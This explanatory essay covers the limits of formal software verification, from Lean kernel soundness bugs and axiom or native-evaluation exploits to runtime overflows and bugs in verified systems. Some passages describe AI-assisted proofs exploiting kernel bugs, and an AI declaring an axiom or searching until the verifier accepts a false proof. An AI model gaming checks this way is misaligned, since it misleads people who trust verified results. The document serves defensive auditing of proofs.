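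Omitting real behavior from a formal model is more dangerous than adding extra behavior. If the model omits some of what the real system does, a proof can succeed even though the system does something wrong in a state the proof didn't cover. If the model instead allows everything the real system does and more, a proof about all the model's behavior still covers the real system, though the extra states may make a true claim impossible to prove.

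The 46 percent is an average for language models working without an agent's tools. Specula, an agent the same team developed for this work, gets full marks for conformance and for the required properties. But the conformance test covers only the steps that occurred in the recorded runs. In one of the team's experiments, the recordings did not include one way of acquiring a lock, so that part of the formal model went unchecked.

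*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recommends translating code into the language of the proof mechanically, using fixed rules based on a definition of what the source language means. A mistake in a rule affects every translation that uses that rule, and fixing the rule corrects them all. A language model, by contrast, may drop an error case in one translation and not in the next. Ideally someone also proves the translator correct, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler. Without such a proof, the translator must also be trusted. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) criticizes what it calls structural gaps in hax, a tool of this kind that translates part of the Rust language into the proof language F*.

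Differential testing takes less work. A fuzzer gives the same inputs to the program and to an executable version of the formal model, and compares the results. Claude's Python interpreter was checked against CPython this way, on 1.7 million random programs. Like any other test, differential testing can't prove that the program and the model are equivalent.

An inaccurate copy of the code can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software library in Lean and sometimes TLA+, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. An engineer can check each bug in the real code, so an error in the copy only wastes some time. A successful proof gives the engineer no bug to check, so trust in the result depends on whether the copy matches the code.

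Code can have bugs even when people write it from a good formal model of the design. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues that programs based on Raft would have had far more bugs without Raft's formal specification, but still contain their programmers' mistaken assumptions.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception. The procedure is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

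On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof, written with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so the same method could have "proved" that a program returning an empty list removes duplicates correctly.

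Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

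Lean's usual input stage rejects the faulty definition, so someone writing an ordinary proof would not have triggered the kernel bug by accident. A proof could reach the bug only through code that passes definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, rejects the suggestion to forbid such code, because an attacker could also write the stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs wherever they come from.

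An agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the verifier accepts is more likely to find such a path than a person trying to understand a theorem.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI also searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in computer security, which found several more programming mistakes. According to the Lean Language Reference, a program could exploit some of the repaired bugs only while running in the same process as the kernel. Others could still be exploited when users exported a proof and checked it again, unless they also used an external checker such as nanoda.

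### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, blames the size of the kernel. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he contrasts Lean and Rocq with systems such as HOL Light, whose kernels contain only a few basic principles of logic. Lists, trees and recursive functions can be defined from those principles. The definitions take much work, but they lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules.

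Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. The proofs take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. When he wrote this on July 30, nanoda had failed too in the only recent example. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes found in Selsam's search. These were deliberate attacks rather than errors in published proofs, but they show that a second checker can reject what the first accepts.

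De Moura argues for using several kernels because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each of them. The Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs, and users with a current version of nanoda were safe. But kernels can share a bug. Lean4lean, a third checker, copied its treatment of data types from the official kernel and had the same fault. Kernels written by different people in different languages offer more protection than copies of the same design.

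One can also prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an early attempt, which had already exposed one soundness bug. In 2026 the proof did not yet cover data types, and de Moura expects that completing this part would have revealed the Collatz bug. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets, so no sequence of accepted steps can lead to a contradiction. Con-leche checks Lean's mathematical library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds.

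The proof about con-leche still requires some trust. Lean's official kernel checked it, which looks circular, but only a deliberately malformed definition triggers the known kernel bugs, and other kernels can check the same proof. The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program may also have faults. Breitner therefore had AI translate the con-leche kernel into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that this version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same fault.

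The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, as mathematicians generally do. Some assumption like this is unavoidable because, by a theorem of Gödel, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare Lean's logic with standard set theory plus an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. Mathematicians already knew that if either system is consistent, so is the other. The paper shows that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. These include ordinary claims that a program meets its specification, because programs and their inputs can be encoded as whole numbers.

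### What to ask when a proof is "checked in Lean"

Most people who read that a theorem or a program has a Lean proof will never inspect a kernel. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, proposes four questions for any such claim, especially when AI wrote the code:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
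3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel?

The first is faithfulness, discussed in the previous section, which can be missing even when nobody has tried to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

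Compiling can be a serious obstacle for very long proofs. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling should also happen in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands, including ones that delete files.

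The third question is whether the proof relies on unproved placeholders or added axioms, both of which appear when Lean lists a theorem's assumptions. Lean's reference manual names three standard axioms that are harmless. The entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and any other axiom needs an explanation. For instance, a model could declare as an axiom that its program meets the duplicates specification and then "prove" the theorem in one line. The kernel would accept this because the theorem follows from the axiom.

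Some axioms come from native evaluation, a shortcut in which Lean compiles a calculation, runs it and trusts the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this can fail. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty text equals a nonempty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms included one for the native calculation, so a reader who had asked the third question would have noticed it.

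For the fourth question, users can run `lake check --paranoid`, which repeats the check with several kernels. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website checked its own 26 Lean files against all four questions. Two no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. Nobody had edited the files, but changes to Lean's own library had made eight theorems depend on a standard axiom that their pages left out. After repairs, every kernel accepted all 26 files. Most of the problems were in the site's English text, where 13 statements claimed more than the files proved.

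According to Lean's manual, trusting a proof that passes all of these checks still means assuming that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, the tool that coordinates the kernels works correctly, and no bug affects every kernel at once.

### Below the proved code

A program needs a compiler and usually a runtime, supporting code that reserves memory and reads files while the program runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tests how much these matter. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a data compression program, and proved that decompressing its compressed data returns the original for any data under one gigabyte. A Claude agent then looked for bugs over a weekend, with the theorems and documentation removed to hide that the code had proofs.

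After more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs 24 for its own records. The computer stores this sum as a 64-bit number, which can be at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results start again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

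The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to write far more. A 156-byte file whose contents were listed as enormous was enough to trigger this. Every program that used Lean's byte arrays relied on the same runtime code. The agent also made lean-zip run out of memory and crash through its archive reader, which had no proofs.

CompCert's record is similar. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert's releases, which are far fewer than in ordinary compilers. Two were in the rules that first interpret the source code, and a few were in the description of what processor instructions do. Most were in the last stage, which expands the instructions and prints them as text. No proof covers these parts, so they must be trusted. The review recommends testing CompCert's description of each processor against the real processor.

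Processors can also be wrong. Early Pentium chips, which Intel sold in 1994, gave slightly wrong answers for some divisions because a table in the hardware lacked a few entries. Hardware can also fail after leaving the factory. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes miscalculate without warning. A proof about the duplicates program assumes that when the processor compares 2 with 3, it finds them different. No analysis of the code can protect against such hardware errors, but running the program on two different processors and comparing the results offers some protection.

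### Where verified systems have failed

A program also depends on its surroundings, such as the operating system, the network and the people who call it. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published the first study of bugs in verified distributed systems. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which had machine-checked proofs in Dafny or Coq, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Jones (2017) quotes this main result in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list.

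Faria (2017), in a reply with the same title, reports that all 16 bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified parts: in the specifications, the tools around the verifier, or the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, despite searching for more than eight months.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the study, explains that the systems made wrong assumptions about the unverified parts. A specification can also guarantee less than users expect. IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. A system could meet this kind of specification and still process a customer's order twice if the network repeated the message. The tools around the verifier must also be trusted, since a script that misreads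 the verifier's output could report a failed proof as a success.

In verified cryptography, it can be hard to tell from outside which code has been verified. Cryspen, a company that develops such code, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade its authors repeatedly saw bugs in unverified wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components remained free of them. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal's encryption.

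The other four were inside the part that was supposed to be verified. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, later raised the total to 16 bugs across six projects and attributed some to wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. A wrong specification or axiom is part of the trusted base even if it is in a file labeled "verified". Users who see only the label can't tell which functions have proofs, or what those proofs assume.

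### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to the idea of guaranteeing a program's behavior by proof. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he distinguished a program as an abstract structure from a program as something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. One can reason about the abstract structure by logic alone, as in mathematics, but finding out what a physical machine will do requires observation. He concluded that a completely reliable proof of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

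Fetzer considers the exception Hoare had made for the reliability of the electronics decisive. One can add axioms about how the processor behaves and deduce what the machine will do, but the conclusion is only as certain as those axioms, and no proof can show that they hold for a particular chip. Fetzer's article angered many computer scientists, and a group of them protested to the journal that published it.

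Fetzer is right about this, and people who verify software mostly agree. A more careful description of what they prove is

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₖ ⟹ the running program meets its specification

where the A's are assumptions about the verifier, the compiler, the processor and the environment. If the program fails to meet its specification, at least one assumption must be false. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₖ is false)

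Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the program's own logic adds nothing to their sum. The proof rules out the loop that stops one element early as a cause of failure, though the hardware may still fail.

Many of the remaining assumptions are also shared by many programs or proofs. Millions of programs depend on the same processor, and thousands of proofs depend on the same kernel, so these parts get far more testing than a shop's program for removing duplicate customers. The overflow in Lean's runtime affected every program that used byte arrays, but one repair to the runtime fixes them all.

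This reply is weaker for assumptions about a particular system's surroundings. The code that connects a verified database to its network may exist only in that database, and many of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in code like this. They had to find them by reading and testing the code, as with any other program.
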